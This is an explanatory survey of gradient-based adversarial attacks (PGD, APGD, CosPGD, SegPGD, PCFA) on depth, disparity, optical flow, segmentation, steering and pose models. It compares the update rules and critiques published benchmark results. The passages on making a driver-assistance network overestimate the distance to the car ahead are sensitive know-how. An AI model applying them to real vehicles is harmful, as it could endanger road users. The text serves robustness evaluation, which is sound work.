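For a model with one output, squared and absolute error give the same sign steps, because their gradients differ only by the positive factor 2|f − r|, which taking the sign removes. RMSProp instead divides the current gradient by a running root mean square of the gradients so far, so the factor doesn't cancel if it changes during the run.

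Suppose the reference in the two-pixel example is 19 m, so the error at the clean image is 1 m. Both objectives first move the pixels to (0.04, 0.04), where the error is 1.36 m. For absolute error, the second pixel's slope is 1 at both steps, so the pixel moves by another 0.04. For squared error, the second pixel's slope rises from 2 to 2.72, so the current slope is above its RMS value and the pixel moves by 0.045. The first pixel moves to 0.058 under absolute error, while under squared error it moves past the peak to 0.064.

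Squared error therefore lengthens the steps while the attack is making progress. The effect is larger when the reference is the clean prediction and a random start leaves the initial error close to zero, because the first gradient is then tiny and the second much larger. With β = 0.9, the second step can be up to 1.38α for a pixel whose output slope is constant. The error does not scale the gradient of a signed objective, which makes RMSProp easier to compare with sign steps.

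### Evidence from attacks

Gowal and colleagues report that Adam gave the most consistent results across the models they attacked and was less sensitive to the step size than other optimisers. They add that Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions. Sign steps were sometimes more efficient, for example on networks with saturating activations such as the sigmoid, whose output flattens for large positive or negative inputs.

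Adam's momentum probably explains part of its tolerance for large steps. If a pixel's gradient alternates between two opposite values, RMSProp still moves the pixel by the full α each time, because the gradient's size hasn't changed. Adam averages past gradients, so the opposite values largely cancel, and with a decay of 0.9 the moves shrink to about 5% of α.

When saturation suddenly cuts a pixel's slope a hundredfold, a sign step keeps its full length, but an RMSProp step shrinks a hundredfold. With β = 0.9, the old slopes take almost 90 steps to fade enough for the pixel to move at close to full length again, which is more steps than many attacks run.

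These findings come from Gowal and colleagues' experience of tuning attacks, and their published comparisons don't isolate the optimiser. Their main attack, which targets a different wrong class at each restart, used Adam with an initial step size of 0.1 on every network, whereas they searched over settings for ordinary PGD. They used the same initial step size throughout partly because they had found this attack less sensitive to its settings than other PGD attacks. The step size was also more than three times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so clipping stopped many early moves at the edge of the box, which makes the exact step size less important.

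Rony and colleagues use RMSProp with momentum to search for the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer, rather than the largest error within a budget. Their attack uses a penalty whose weight adapts during the run. With 1,000 iterations, its ℓ2 version succeeded on every CIFAR-10 test image across three networks, with a typical perturbation length of 0.38. APGD combined with a search over budgets matched that length but needed more than 5,000 forward passes per image. On ImageNet, the two attacks' lengths were 0.35 and 0.34, respectively.

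This shows that an RMSProp-based attack can be competitive, but not that RMSProp is the reason, because Rony and colleagues also smoothed the penalty weight, chose an existing penalty function that suited their problem and reduced the step size during the run. Their results tables compare complete attacks. They show the effect of smoothing separately on one handwritten digit, where it reduced the perturbation length from 2.13 to 1.71.

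The two analyses by Tao and colleagues mostly concern transfer. In the 2023 experiments, they found that their adaptive attack without momentum consistently beat the basic iterative method, while the version with momentum remained competitive with MI-FGSM in black-box attacks. The 2025 attack, AdaMI, scales each pixel by the running average of its squared momentum instead of its squared gradient. With β = 0 and no stabilising constant, it is exactly MI-FGSM. They report that this scaling improved transfer and made the perturbations less visible. Better transfer need not mean a larger error on the attacked model, so these results are little help in choosing an update for a robustness test.

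The closest evidence for regression comes from outside perception. *Towards Universal Solvers* (Sun, 2025) attacks neural operators, networks that take a whole function as input, such as the initial state of a fluid, and predict its later state. The attack takes ten Adam-style steps within an ℓ2 budget to increase the squared difference between the network's prediction and a conventional numerical solver's output. The solver recomputes its output for the perturbed input, and the gradient passes through both the network and the solver. Sun chose Adam to make the loss rise more smoothly and steadily, but that doesn't show that Adam reaches a higher loss than other updates.

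Sun's algorithm also rescales every Adam step to the same ℓ2 length. Bias correction therefore has almost no effect, because the rescaling cancels any factor common to all input values. The steps also no longer shrink near a peak, and Adam's scaling can only change how the movement is divided between input values. The algorithm then shortens the perturbation without changing its direction, so on a nearly linear objective it has the ℓ2 problem described above.

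A later version of Sun's study compares other update rules, and their ranking depends on the equation. One rule discards the old perturbation at every step and jumps to the edge of the allowed set in the current best direction. On Burgers' equation, a simple one-dimensional model of fluid flow, this rule found large errors within a few steps. Rules that added to the old perturbation took longer but sometimes reached slightly larger errors. On the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, adding gradual steepest-ascent steps produced the largest average error, well above the jumping rule's.

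The choice of objective had a large effect in the same experiments. At the largest Burgers budget, attacking the full difference between network and solver gave an average error of 0.73 over 50 inputs, compared with about 0.10 and 0.09 for two other objectives. Croce and Hein also found that the objective mattered more than the step rule in their classifier experiments.

### What the convergence guarantees assume

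In theory, adaptive updates converge on problems where sign steps may not. Tao and colleagues cite a bound on AdaGrad's regret, which is the total amount by which a run's objective values fall short of the value at the best point. For an input with n pixels, regret grows no faster than n√T over T steps, and more slowly when most slopes are zero. The average shortfall per step therefore falls at least as fast as 1/√T, so taking four times as many steps halves the bound on the average. This bound also holds for the best image in the run, which is at least as good as the average, but it does not by itself cover the last image. Tao and colleagues also prove that AdaMI converges at the optimal rate for convex problems.

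Convexity is the critical assumption. An attack maximises its objective, so the objective must be concave over the allowed set, with no separate peaks. In the two-pixel example, the objective is concave for increasing the predicted distance but not for decreasing it, because it then has a valley at δ₁ = 0.06. If δ₁ starts at 0.08, RMSProp raises it to 0.1 and lowers the second pixel's perturbation to −0.1. The prediction ends 0.1 m above its clean value, although the best attack would have lowered it by 2.3 m.

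Deep networks don't satisfy the concavity assumption either. Their layers combine many nonlinear functions of the pixels, so the objective can have many peaks, as Mądry and colleagues found. A convergence proof for concave objectives therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack on a deep network reaches the highest peak.

In regression, even a linear model can violate the assumption. Its signed error is linear in the pixels and so satisfies the assumption, but its squared error rises on both sides of the point where the error is zero. An adaptive update that starts on the side with the smaller maximum error is no more guaranteed to find the larger one than a sign step is.

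## How is PGD used on depth, disparity and optical flow?

Many perception models output values for every pixel. A monocular depth network, which works from a single photograph, gives one depth per pixel, and a stereo network gives one disparity. An optical flow network gives two values per pixel, the horizontal and vertical motion, so it produces more than 900,000 numbers for a 1,242 by 375 pixel frame, a typical size in the KITTI driving dataset.

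### One objective from many pixels

The usual attack objective for such a dense output, as Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2024), in *CosPGD*, describe it, is the sum of the losses at all pixels:

J(x) = Σᵢ L(f(x)ᵢ, rᵢ),

where f(x)ᵢ is the output at pixel i, rᵢ is the reference output there, and L is a loss for one pixel, such as the squared error or the end-point error. The sign step and the projection stay the same. Dividing J by the number of pixels gives the mean loss, which leads to the same sign steps.

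A sum does not depend on where the errors are. Suppose one perturbation adds an error of 1 pixel to each of 100 motion vectors, and another adds an error of 150 pixels to only one of them. The second has the larger total, 150 against 100, although it damages only 1% of the output. With squared error, the totals are 22,500 and 100.

The same thing happens inside each gradient. Changing one input pixel affects many output pixels, and the slope of J with respect to that input pixel is the sum of the slopes from all of them. If raising an input pixel increases the error at ten output pixels with a slope of 1 each, but reduces it at one output pixel with a slope of −15, the total is −5 and the sign step lowers the input pixel. This makes ten output pixels more accurate and one less accurate. Squared error gives more weight to outputs with larger errors, so pixels that are already far off gain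 even more influence as the attack goes on.

The unit of the output also affects which pixels contribute most to the attack's loss. Depth is a constant divided by disparity. If the constant is 400, a disparity of 10 pixels means a depth of 40 m, and underestimating the disparity by one pixel gives 44.4 m. At a disparity of 50 pixels, the same error changes the depth from 8 m to 8.16 m. An attack on the mean disparity error weights the two errors equally, while an attack on the mean depth error gives the distant object's error about 27 times the weight.

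The sum is the right objective if the evaluator wants the largest mean error, so this becomes a problem only when the score measures something else, such as how many pixels are wrong or how closely the whole output matches a target.

### SegPGD and the right-or-wrong label

Researchers first dealt with this mismatch in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. The score depends on how many pixels have the wrong class, but cross-entropy keeps growing at a pixel after its class has changed. PGD can therefore keep raising the loss at pixels that are already misclassified without causing any new errors.

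Gu and colleagues' SegPGD (2022) splits the pixels into those the network still classifies correctly and those it gets wrong, and weights the two groups differently:

J = (1 − λ) · (sum of losses at correct pixels) + λ · (sum of losses at wrong pixels).

According to the conference slides for *CosPGD*, SegPGD's weight λ is (t − 1)/2T at step t of T. It starts at 0, so the attack first targets only correctly classified pixels. It then rises toward 1/2, the value at which correctly and wrongly classified pixels count equally and SegPGD becomes ordinary PGD. Gu and colleagues increase λ because an attack that ignores wrongly classified pixels runs out of pixels to target, and some of the ignored pixels may return to the correct class.

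Regression has no built-in division between correct and wrong pixels. Whether an estimate of 20.3 m counts as correct for a true depth of 20 m depends on the tolerance someone sets. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore say that SegPGD cannot be applied directly to regression, though they include it in some of their regression tests. For image deblurring, they applied it by checking whether the output value equals the reference value.

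Two real-valued numbers almost never match exactly, so under that rule nearly every pixel counts as wrong and gets the same weight. Scaling the loss by a common factor doesn't change the sign of its gradient, which sets the step, so SegPGD should behave like PGD. The optical flow results are largely consistent with this. After 40 iterations of a targeted attack on KITTI, the average distance to the target is 7.53 pixels with SegPGD and 7.3 with PGD.

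### How CosPGD weights each pixel

CosPGD replaces the two fixed weights with a continuous one, which depends on how closely the output at a pixel aligns with its reference. Each run works like this:

1. Add uniform random noise between −ε and ε to the clean image.
2. Run the network and apply a softmax to the outputs at each pixel. The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive values that add up to 1, by exponentiating each number and dividing by the total.
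3. Turn the reference into the same form. For a class label this is a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. For a continuous reference it is another softmax.
4. Compute the cosine similarity cᵢ of the two lists, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.
5. Multiply the loss at each pixel by cᵢ in an untargeted attack, or by 1 − cᵢ in a targeted one, and add up the results.
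6. Take a sign step that increases this sum in an untargeted attack or decreases it in a targeted one. Then clip the image and repeat from step 2.

An untargeted attack therefore concentrates on pixels where the prediction is still close to the reference, and a targeted attack on pixels where it is still far from the target.

In a segmentation network with three classes, one pixel might have a probability of 0.7 for the correct class and 0.2 and 0.1 for the others, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.36 and a cosine of 0.95. Another pixel, which the attack has already flipped, might have 0.1 for the correct class and 0.8 and 0.1 for the others, which gives a cross-entropy of 2.30 and a cosine of 0.12. Without weights, the flipped pixel contributes more than six times as much to the objective as the first. Weighting each cross-entropy by its cosine changes the contributions to 0.34 for the first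 pixel and 0.28 for the flipped one.

If the attack pushes the flipped pixel further, to a probability of 0.01 for the correct class and 0.98 for one of the others, the pixel's cross-entropy doubles to 4.61 but its weighted loss drops to about 0.05. Increasing the weighted loss can therefore make the pixel more accurate again if backpropagation runs through the weight as well as the loss. Treating the weight as a constant within each step avoids this.

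Agnihotri and colleagues tested the weighting most thoroughly on segmentation. The figures below are for DeepLabV3, a standard segmentation network, on the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs with a budget of 8/255. They give the mean intersection over union in per cent, a measure of the overlap between predicted and true regions, so lower means a stronger attack:

| Attack | 3 iterations | 10 iterations | 100 iterations |
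|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.69 | 7.02 | 7.01 |
| APGD | 13.74 | 6.50 | 5.14 |
| SegPGD | 6.76 | 3.84 | 2.15 |
| CosPGD | 4.44 | 0.69 | 0.005 |

Running PGD for 100 iterations instead of 10 does not make the attack stronger. APGD's adaptive step size helps a little, but changing the weights in the objective reduces the score to almost zero, so here too the objective matters more than the step-size rule.

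The cosine weights largely lose their advantage on a network trained to resist attacks. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked a UPerNet segmentation network that Croce and colleagues had trained to resist attacks at a budget of 4/255, using APGD's step rule with each of the two weightings. After 300 iterations at 8/255, the SegPGD weights left a score of 38.69 and the cosine weights 39.52. At 12/255 the scores were 11.27 and 12.66, so SegPGD was slightly stronger at both budgets. Replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which squashes each output separately, weakened the cosine attack, raising its score at 12/255 to 21.09, so the choice of normalisation can matter more than the choice between the two attacks.

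### What the softmax does to two outputs, or one

A softmax makes sense for class scores because it gives the network's probabilities. It is an odd choice for a motion vector, because the softmax of two outputs u and v depends only on u − v. Adding 10 pixels to both components therefore changes the motion but not the softmax.

The next table applies the formula to a targeted attack whose target is zero motion. The softmax of the target is (0.5, 0.5).

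| Predicted motion (u, v), in pixels | Distance to target | Weight, 1 − c |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| (3, 0) | 3.0 | 0.26 |
| (20, 0) | 20.0 | 0.29 |
| (10, 9) | 13.5 | 0.09 |
| (10, 10) | 14.1 | 0 |

A pixel that moves diagonally by 14 pixels gets no weight, although it is far from the target. For horizontal motion, the weight does grow with distance, but only up to about three pixels. The cosine therefore acts almost like a switch for most moving pixels, with a weight near 0.29 wherever the two components differ by more than a few pixels. This may still be useful in a targeted attack, because it reduces the influence of pixels that already match the target.

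Depth and disparity models output one number per pixel, and the softmax of a single number is always 1. The prediction and the reference therefore both become 1, and so does their cosine similarity. Untargeted CosPGD multiplies each pixel's loss by this similarity, which makes it identical to PGD. Targeted CosPGD multiplies the loss by one minus the similarity, so the gradient is zero and the attack never changes the image after its random start. Replacing the softmax with a sigmoid doesn't help, because sigmoid outputs are positive and the cosine similarity of any two positive numbers is 1.

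Agnihotri and colleagues name disparity as a task where the weight comes from the softmax of the reference, but they report no disparity results and don't discuss this case. According to PyPI's *CosPGD* page, which documents their Python package, users should switch off one-hot encoding for regression and supply references of the same shape as the predictions. The page doesn't specify the dimension along which the package takes the softmax, so anyone using CosPGD on a depth map would need to check the code first.

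Many stereo networks compute a score for each candidate disparity before combining the scores into one number, so an attack could take the cosine over those scores. It could instead weight each pixel by the size of its error. If eᵢ is the absolute error at a pixel and s is a chosen scale, the weight s/(s + eᵢ) turns the loss into s·eᵢ/(s + eᵢ), which cannot exceed s. With s set to 3 pixels, an error of 3 contributes 1.5 and an error of 300 contributes 2.97, so no single pixel can dominate the sum. This weighting works for any number of outputs, but it is a different attack and would need its own tests.

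### The targeted test on RAFT

Agnihotri and colleagues compared PGD and CosPGD on RAFT, a widely used optical flow network, with zero motion everywhere as the target. The budget was about 8/255 and the step size was 0.01, roughly a third of the budget. They used the validation sets of KITTI 2015 (real street scenes) and Sintel (scenes from an animated film).

Their illustration for KITTI shows a street with a moving car. The clean prediction has an end-point error of 31.1 pixels to the target. After 5 iterations the error is 14.42 with PGD and 14.28 with CosPGD, and after 40 it is 7.32 and 4.84. The outline of the car and a tree trunk are still visible in the PGD result, while CosPGD has erased the trunk and blended the car into its background. The four errors after attack match the rounded averages over the whole dataset, so they are probably those averages rather than errors for this scene.

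The averages on KITTI, in pixels, are:

| Iterations | To target, PGD | To target, CosPGD | From clean prediction, PGD | From clean prediction, CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 11.4 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 22.1 | 23.4 |
| 20 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 24.6 | 25.8 |
| 40 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 25.0 | 27.4 |

CosPGD and PGD perform equally for the first five iterations, when nearly every pixel is still far from the target. After 40 iterations, the remaining distance to the target is a third smaller with CosPGD. CosPGD also gets closer in 20 iterations than PGD does in 40, and both take about the same time per iteration. On KITTI, 40 iterations took 38.3 minutes with CosPGD and 37.5 with PGD.

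On the "clean" version of Sintel, which has plainer rendering, PGD ends 2.8 pixels from the target and CosPGD 1.6. On the "final" version, which adds effects such as motion blur, the distances are 2.6 and 1.3. PGD gets no closer on either version between 20 and 40 iterations, and on the final version its distance rises slightly, from 2.5 to 2.6. Both attacks use a fixed step size and return the last image, so shrinking the step or keeping the best iterate might have brought PGD somewhat closer to the target.

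The errors at individual pixels fit the idea that the cosine balances the attack across pixels. After 40 iterations on KITTI, CosPGD brings more pixels very close to the target than PGD does, and its largest remaining errors are much smaller.

Using squared error might achieve the same effect more simply than the cosine weighting, depending on the pixel loss, which the CosPGD formula leaves open. The gradient of the end-point error has the same length whether a vector is 0.1 or 30 pixels from the target, so vectors that are nearly there influence each step as much as those that are far away. Reducing their weight lets the attack focus on the rest. Squared error already does this, because its gradient shrinks in proportion to the distance. Comparing PGD with both losses would show how much the cosine adds.

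### Untargeted attacks come out even

The zero-motion target also limits the error. The attack is finished once every predicted vector is zero, and by then RAFT's prediction has moved by 31.1 pixels on average. In plots from Agnihotri and colleagues, untargeted attacks on the same network and dataset pushed the mean end-point error above 100 pixels, so the untargeted attack is better for finding the largest error.

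CosPGD has no advantage in this setting. The two attacks reach very similar mean errors at every number of iterations, but CosPGD produces a smaller share of outliers, which the paper defines as pixels with an error above 3 pixels or above 5% of the true motion.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that PGD makes drastic changes at a few pixels while CosPGD makes moderate changes at many more. The outlier share suggests the opposite, because an equal mean error with fewer outliers means the error is concentrated on fewer pixels. Suppose the mean error is 60 pixels under both attacks, with 90% outliers under one and 83% under the other. The remaining pixels have errors of at most 3 pixels and add almost nothing to the mean, so the outliers must average about 67 pixels under the first attack and 72 under the second.

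Their other evidence is a set of error maps for four scenes, in which CosPGD's changes look more widespread. But they divide each map by its own largest error, so a single extreme pixel under PGD makes the rest of its map look untouched. The maps suggest that PGD produces more extreme peaks, but they can't show which attack damages more of the image.

The CosPGD paper acknowledges that PGD can match CosPGD in some untargeted settings, since a small change everywhere and a large change in a few places can raise the mean error by the same amount. A second reason is that the softmax can remove large differences between the prediction and the target. If the true motion is (10, 0) and the attack pushes the prediction to (100, 0), both have a softmax of almost exactly (1, 0). The cosine similarity therefore stays at 1, and the pixel keeps its full weight despite an error of 90.

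Image deblurring gives a larger set of untargeted results on a dense output, this time with three colour values per pixel. Agnihotri and colleagues measured the quality of the attacked output by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, where a lower value means a stronger attack:

| Network | PGD, 5 iterations | CosPGD, 5 iterations | PGD, 20 iterations | CosPGD, 20 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
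| Restormer | 11.41 | 11.36 | 7.58 | 7.59 |
| Baseline | 10.15 | 10.15 | 7.85 | 7.85 |
| NAFNet | 10.27 | 8.67 | 5.95 | 5.81 |
| NAFNet, adversarially trained | 15.76 | 17.33 | 12.73 | 12.30 |

PGD and CosPGD are almost equally strong on the first two networks. The softmax would explain this, because it always turns three colour values between 0 and 1 into nearly equal shares. The cosine therefore stays above roughly two thirds however wrong the colour is, and it is exactly 1 for two shades of grey. On ordinary NAFNet, CosPGD is well ahead after 5 iterations but only slightly ahead after 20. On the adversarially trained version, PGD is stronger at first but weaker by the end.

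Short runs can also give a misleading comparison of the networks. NAFNet appears marginally more robust than Baseline after 5 iterations of PGD (10.27 dB against 10.15 dB), but is clearly less robust after 20 (5.95 dB against 7.85 dB).

### PCFA and the choice of target

Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn designed their perturbation-constrained flow attack (PCFA) in 2022 for optical flow. It minimises the average end-point error to a target flow under an ℓ2 budget. It uses L-BFGS instead of sign steps. This optimiser estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients and uses it to choose the direction and length of each step. PCFA adds a penalty when the perturbation exceeds the budget, instead of projecting, and keeps pixel values valid by writing each pixel as a smooth, bounded function of a new variable.

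Agnihotri and colleagues compared PCFA with CosPGD on four flow networks, over KITTI and both versions of Sintel, with three random seeds and 20 steps per attack. They used two targets. One was zero motion and the other was the negative of the clean prediction, which reverses every vector. On KITTI, the average distances in pixels were:

| Network and target | To target, CosPGD | To target, PCFA | From clean prediction, CosPGD | From clean prediction, PCFA |
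|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT, zero | 3.75 | 3.63 | 29.09 | 29.17 |
| RAFT, reversed | 17.97 | 17.81 | 48.83 | 48.93 |
| SpyNet, zero | 5.31 | 5.35 | 9.00 | 9.01 |
| SpyNet, reversed | 16.47 | 16.44 | 12.10 | 12.08 |

The paper's table of these results swaps the two kinds of distance. The order given here matches the paper's bar charts and is consistent with a successful attack.

CosPGD and PCFA differ by less than 0.25 pixels on either measure in all 24 combinations of network, dataset and target, and neither is consistently stronger. CosPGD used PCFA's settings here, including the change of variables, so the comparison provides little evidence about sign steps or clipping. The cosine weight had no measurable benefit, unlike in the ℓ∞ test on RAFT.

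Changing the target had a far larger effect than changing the attack. With the same budget, RAFT's prediction moved by 29 pixels when the target was zero and by 49 when it was the reversed flow. The reversed flow lies in the same direction from the clean prediction as zero but twice as far away, so an attack aimed at it does not stop when a vector reaches zero.

The target also affects how robust a network appears. The attack towards zero flow moved the predictions of SpyNet, an older and smaller network, by only 9 pixels, compared with 29 for RAFT. But SpyNet's clean vectors averaged at most 14.3 pixels, the sum of the distance they moved and the distance left. They started less than half as far from zero as RAFT's, so their smaller movement is not good evidence that SpyNet is more robust.

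### What the 2025 benchmarks run

Early attacks on depth and stereo networks, including two by Wong and colleagues from 2020, each used their own objective and choice of networks. Their results show that dense outputs are vulnerable, but the differences in setup prevent readers from using them to compare networks or attacks.

Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues (2025) built *DISPBENCH* as a common test for disparity. It runs untargeted FGSM, basic iterative method, PGD, APGD and CosPGD attacks on two older convolutional stereo networks, GWCNet and CFNet, and two that use transformers, STTR and a lighter version of it. The attack evaluation uses KITTI 2015 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a step size of 0.01, the same as in the RAFT test. KITTI-trained versions were available only for GWCNet and STTR.

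*DISPBENCH* does not rank the attacks. It shows their results in a single appendix plot, gives no numbers for them in the text, and analyzes only image corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. On KITTI, the newer STTR had larger errors than GWCNet under every corruption, but the ranking of networks may differ under PGD.

A ranking of PGD against CosPGD on disparity would be hard to interpret in any case. *DISPBENCH* describes the CosPGD weight as the cosine between the distributions of the predictions and the reference, but it doesn't define a distribution for a single disparity value. If the softmax is taken at each pixel, untargeted CosPGD is the same as PGD, and any difference between their results would come from the random starts. If some other normalisation is used, the benchmark would be testing an attack that the CosPGD paper did not evaluate.

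FlowBench (2025), the counterpart for optical flow, shares authors with both CosPGD and PCFA. Flow is easier to benchmark this way because each pixel has two outputs, which is enough for CosPGD's cosine similarity to be informative.

The obvious next models to test are depth and stereo foundation models, which are trained on very large mixed datasets so that one network works across many kinds of scene. Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues plan to extend their tool to stereo foundation models such as StereoAnything.

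Many monocular models predict depth only up to an unknown scale and shift, so evaluators fit the best scale and shift to each prediction before measuring its error. If an attack doubles every predicted depth, the fit removes the change and the attack adds no measured error, although a system that relied on the raw output would place everything twice as far away. If the final score includes the fit but the attack's objective does not, PGD can use its whole budget on a change that doesn't affect the score. Under squared error the fit has a simple formula, so an evaluator can include it in the objective and differentiate through it.

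## What has PGD shown on distance, steering and pose estimates?

When a model outputs only a few numbers, an attack doesn't have to balance errors across thousands of pixels. The errors are also easier to interpret. For example, a car might overestimate the distance to the next vehicle by 10 m. Tests on these models have found large errors, but many of the tests don't report the settings needed to compare one attack with another.

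### The distance to the car ahead

OpenPilot is open-source driver-assistance software from the company Comma.ai. Its neural network, Supercombo, takes in camera images and predicts the lane lines, the position of the vehicle ahead (the lead vehicle) and a driving plan. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacked its distance estimates on recorded driving videos. They perturbed only the part of each frame that shows the lead vehicle, and measured the error from the model's own prediction on the clean frame. The average errors in metres, by distance to the lead vehicle, were:

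| Distance | Gaussian noise | FGSM | CAP-Attack | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 m | 0.30 | 18.34 | 29.62 | 34.45 |
| 20–40 m | 0.01 | 4.25 | 6.73 | 8.43 |
| 40–60 m | 0.03 | 3.92 | 6.42 | 8.11 |
| 60–80 m | 0.14 | 4.65 | 6.83 | 8.49 |

*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CAP-Attack, an attack on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

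Positive errors are overestimates, so all three gradient attacks made the lead vehicle seem farther away. Auto-PGD made a vehicle in the nearest range, at most 20 m away, seem about 34 m farther away than it did on the clean frame.

Auto-PGD's average error is between 1.8 and 2.1 times FGSM's in every range. The extra iterations may explain this, but so might a larger budget ε, because doubling ε roughly doubles the error of a model that is nearly linear within the budget. Chen and colleagues do not state ε, the step size or the number of iterations, and they give the objective only as a general loss. CAP-Attack, as they describe it, penalises large perturbations instead of fixing a budget. The table therefore shows that Supercombo is vulnerable, but not how much Auto-PGD's step rule contributes to the error.

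The averages also keep the sign of each error, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. An average of 0.01 m under noise could come from errors of 3 m in both directions. For random perturbations on videos from the same dataset, Zhou and colleagues report an average error of 0.15 m across all distances, with a standard deviation of 2.56 m. Noise therefore moves individual predictions much more than Chen and colleagues' table suggests, though still much less than the attacks do at close range.

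Chen and colleagues suggest that the errors are largest at close range because a nearby vehicle fills more of the image, which gives the attack more pixels to change. This would explain why the errors drop after 20 m, but not why they then stay flat. A car at 50 m covers about a third as many pixels as one at 30 m, yet Auto-PGD's error is about 8 m at both distances. This may be because the same percentage error in a car's apparent width causes a larger error in metres when the car is farther away.

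Auto-PGD beat CAP-Attack by less than 5 m in every range, which is small compared with the difference between the two groups' results for CAP-Attack. On 200 videos, Zhou and colleagues measured average errors under CAP-Attack of 18.65, 16.15, 14.52 and 8.65 m for the same four ranges. Their figure is 11 m lower than Chen and colleagues' in the nearest range and more than twice as high in the next two. A different choice of videos, software version or settings could therefore reverse the ranking of the two attacks.

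Chen and colleagues also retrained the model on a mixture of perturbed frames. The error under Auto-PGD at 0–20 m fell from 34.45 m to 5.84 m, but they appear to have tested the retrained model on frames perturbed in advance. A fresh attack on that model might cause larger errors. At long range under Gaussian noise, the retrained model underestimated distances by an average of 43.04 m, compared with an average error of 0.14 m before retraining.

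### A stop-sign detector with the opposite ranking

Chen and colleagues ran most of the same attacks on YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, which they set up to find only stop signs. Their main score was the mean average precision, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of signs found. A detection counts as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the area they cover together. RP2 is an attack designed for printed changes to real signs. Lower scores mean a stronger attack:

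| Attack | Mean average precision | Share of signs found |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 70.49% | 63.06% |
| FGSM | 72.65% | 61.04% |
| RP2 | 88.97% | 83.77% |
| Auto-PGD | 95.09% | 89.34% |

Auto-PGD caused the largest errors on the distance model but the least damage to the stop-sign detector. Chen and colleagues remark in passing that its impact is limited in a single-class task. A detector with one class cannot mistake a stop sign for another kind of sign, so an attack has fewer ways to succeed. But FGSM lowered the same detector's score by far more, so the single class does not explain the difference between the two attacks.

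A poor setup is the more likely explanation. If Auto-PGD starts from the clean image, clipping turns its large first step into the FGSM step. Auto-PGD also keeps its best iterate, so it cannot end with a lower objective value than FGSM when both use the same budget, objective and starting image. Therefore, one of these differed between the two attacks, the implementation was faulty, or a higher loss did not worsen detection. The last is possible because a detector's loss can rise when its boxes shift slightly, even if they still overlap the true boxes enough to count as correct.

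The strong effect of noise also suggests that the perturbations differed in size. Gaussian noise does not limit how much a single pixel can change, and Chen and colleagues do not state its variance. The detector missed more than a third of the signs under random noise, possibly because the images were very noisy.

This failure also weakens the distance comparison, whose settings are just as unclear. But a failed attack can only make a model look too robust, so Auto-PGD's 34.45 m error still shows that the distance model can be that far off. The evidence is weaker for the claim that Auto-PGD is nearly twice as strong as FGSM.

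### Steering angles

Deng and colleagues tested three networks on road photographs: Epoch, Nvidia's DAVE-2 and a version of the image classifier VGG16 adapted for steering. They counted an attack as successful if it shifted the steering prediction by 0.3. That is a large shift for the task, since a model that always predicts 0 has a typical error of only 0.21 on their test images.

Their closest relative of PGD was an iterated form of FGSM with a target output, which took five iterations with its perturbation parameter set to 0.01. They do not explain whether 0.01 limits each step or the whole perturbation. They also ran an optimisation attack that used Adam for up to 100 iterations, with a penalty on the perturbation's ℓ2 length instead of a fixed budget. The success rates were:

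| Attack | Epoch | DAVE-2 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 59.2% | 31.8% | 16.2% |
| Adam-based attack | 91.2% | 99.3% | 95.8% |

Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the optimiser, but the attacks also differ in how many iterations they run and how large a perturbation they allow. Five steps of 0.01 can change a pixel by at most 0.05. At Adam's learning rate of 0.005, 100 steps could change a pixel by about 0.5 if the penalty allowed it.

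The weaker attack, iterated FGSM, also gives a misleading ranking of the three networks. VGG16 looks the most robust under it and Epoch the least, while the Adam-based attack succeeds least often on Epoch. Deng and colleagues recommend complex networks partly because VGG16 resisted iterated FGSM, but the Adam-based attack succeeded on VGG16 more than 95% of the time.

The Adam-based attack is set to move the prediction 0.3 away from the clean one, and in an example image it moved Epoch's prediction by 0.31. Iterated FGSM moved the same prediction by only 0.07. Neither attack is designed to maximize the steering error. Running an attack with a signed objective once in each direction would show how far beyond 0.3 the angle could go.

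### The movement of a camera

A monocular pose network takes two successive frames from one camera and predicts how the camera moved and turned between them. *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Pose Estimation* (Chawla, Varma and colleagues, 2022) applied PGD to SC-Depth, which trains a pose network and a depth network together. The experiments used KITTI driving sequences 09 and 10, and the attack perturbed both frames in each pair.

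Chawla and colleagues started the attack from the clean frames and changed each pixel by 1 per step on the 0 to 255 scale. They set the number of steps with Kurakin and colleagues' rule, which gives 5 steps for a budget of 4 and 20 for a budget of 16. At the two smallest budgets Chawla and colleagues tested, 0.25 and 0.5, the rule gives only one step, so the attack is the same as FGSM.

Their untargeted attack raised the loss used in training, which mostly measures how well the predicted depth and motion reproduce one frame from the other. Their targeted attacks tried to reverse the predicted left or right turn (the yaw), the forward motion, or the whole pose. The table gives the error under attack as a multiple of the clean error:

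| Attack | Budget | Movement error, 09 | Movement error, 10 | Rotation error, 09 | Rotation error, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 16 | 2.50 | 3.19 | 3.11 | 3.29 |
| Reverse the yaw | 4 | 4.83 | 5.75 | 18.46 | 17.83 |
| Reverse the forward motion | 4 | 2.16 | 2.30 | 3.65 | 3.16 |
| Reverse the whole pose | 4 | 1.51 | 3.07 | 8.35 | 7.75 |

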